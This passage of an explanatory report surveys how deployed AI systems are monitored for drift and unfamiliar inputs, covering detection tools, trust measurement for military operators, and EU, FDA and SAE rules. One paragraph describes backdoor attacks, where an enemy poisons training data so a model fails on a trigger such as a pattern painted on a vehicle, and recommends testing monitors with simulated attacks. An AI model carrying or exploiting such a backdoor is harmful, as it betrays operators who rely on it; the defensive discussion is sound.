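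DataEval also tries to avoid alarms about trivial differences. Its batch test based on reconstruction error counts a batch as at most 75 inputs, so the average error must rise by about 0.2 standard deviations to trigger an alarm. Another test measures the uncertainty of the model's predictions, so it isn't triggered by a change in lighting that doesn't affect their confidence. But DataEval acknowledges that this test misses inputs on which the model is confidently wrong.

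*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the National Academies' report on testing for the US Air Force, says that AI models cannot robustly detect whether data are out of distribution. The chapter also considers backdoor attacks, in which an enemy tampers with the training data so that the model fails when it encounters a particular trigger, such as a pattern painted on a vehicle. Because testers cannot try every possible trigger, the chapter recommends building a separate monitor that checks performance during use, then making the model fail through a simulated attack to test whether the monitor detects the failure.

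The same approach would suit ordinary drift. Testers could, for instance, feed a system images from a dirty sensor and record whether the monitor raises an alarm. To test the monitor and operator together, they would also need to measure whether the operator noticed the alarm, understood it and responded suitably in time.

The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) aims to measure operators' trust in AI systems. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, launched it with the US Defense Department in 2023. The university's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* says there were no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI systems. CaTE is meant to develop these standards, along with methods for gathering evidence that a system is safe and reliable before the military uses it.

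*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, 2025) describes measures of trust collected from more than 80 soldiers in table-top exercises, mock combat, simulations and engineering trials of AI-enabled weapons. Such measures are necessary but do not show on their own whether trust is calibrated. A rise in soldiers' average trust from 6 to 8 out of 10 would be an improvement only if the system deserved it. Researchers also need to know how reliable the system was in the same situations, and whether the soldiers relied on it less when it was likely to be wrong.

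Mezzacappa also quotes the Defense Department's strategy for responsible AI, which links "warfighter trust" to education, real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and user feedback. On this view, monitoring should directly benefit operators. The human experiments above suggest caution about displaying these confidence measures, because people often don't use them well without training.

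*Using Drift Planning to Improve Safety of Visual Navigation*, by Hansen, Echeverria and Pons of the Software Engineering Institute, describes Portend, a tool for drones that find their position from camera images. Engineers use it to tune a monitor in advance to detect when drift has pushed the navigation model's performance below a set threshold. Hansen and colleagues report that it detected drift effectively and allowed users to take corrective action. An alarm linked to performance is easier to act on because the operator learns that the drone's estimated position may be wrong, not just that the images have changed.

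### What laws, guidance and standards require

The EU AI Act sets the most detailed binding duties of the rules considered here. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies and unexpected performance, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or override its output and to stop the system.

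Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an organisation using a high-risk system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the organisation has reason to believe the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. The loss of one site's results in a British monitoring trial shows why keeping these records matters.

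Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The provider could hardly do this without some way of detecting drift, but the Act does not prescribe a particular test. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions, but does not set a figure.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Rotalinti and colleagues expect AI medical devices to count as high-risk because they fall under that law.

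In the United States, medical device manufacturers must by law report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. This duty applies after harm has occurred, and a slow loss of accuracy may never lead to a report, because nobody connects a missed diagnosis with the software.

The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) guidance on predetermined change control plans addresses model updates more directly. Rotalinti and colleagues describe such a plan as setting out the changes a manufacturer expects to make, how it will validate them and how it will reverse an update that makes performance worse. The guidance is a recommendation and a plan is optional, but once the FDA has authorised one, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application, provided it follows the plan. In 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts also published ten principles,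 again as guidance, for machine learning in medical devices, which include monitoring deployed models.

According to the British expert consensus, which has no legal force of its own, emerging guidance makes the manufacturer mainly responsible for monitoring and managing drift. Regulators usually rely on audits and the manufacturer's legal duties to check that it has a suitable process, rather than monitoring the data themselves. Rotalinti and colleagues also point out that drift can raise legal problems even when patients are safe. For example, under UK data protection law, a system that becomes inaccurate for one group of people may be processing their data unfairly, and equality law may also apply.

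SAE J3016, a voluntary standard for road vehicles, defines terms including the operating domain and the levels of driving automation. At level 3, the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must take over when the system signals, so safety depends on an early enough warning. The standard does not specify how reliably a system must detect that a person must take over. The NTSB found a similar gap in US government policy on automated vehicles in 2019, saying that the policy offered no means of evaluating a driving system.

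None of these documents sets a required detection rate for drift or for unfamiliar inputs.

| Document | Legal status | Main requirement or advice | Required detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | Human oversight and monitoring throughout the system's life | None |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Guidance, although an authorised plan sets conditions for updates | Plan, validate and if necessary reverse changes | None |
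| British expert consensus | Advice | Set warning and action thresholds according to risk | None |
| SAE J3016 | Voluntary standard | Define the operating domain and the driver's role | None |

A single legal minimum for detecting unfamiliar inputs would be hard to write, because a company could meet it with an easy test, such as showing handwritten digits to a traffic camera system. A more useful rule might require companies to publish their test inputs, the detection rate for each kind and the false alarm rate.

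For now, each organisation has to choose its own thresholds and justify them. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest basing them on the consequences of error. More false positives may be acceptable in a screening system if they mainly create extra work, but a system that diagnoses patients or decides who needs urgent care may need much tighter limits, because even a small rise in missed cases could seriously harm patients.
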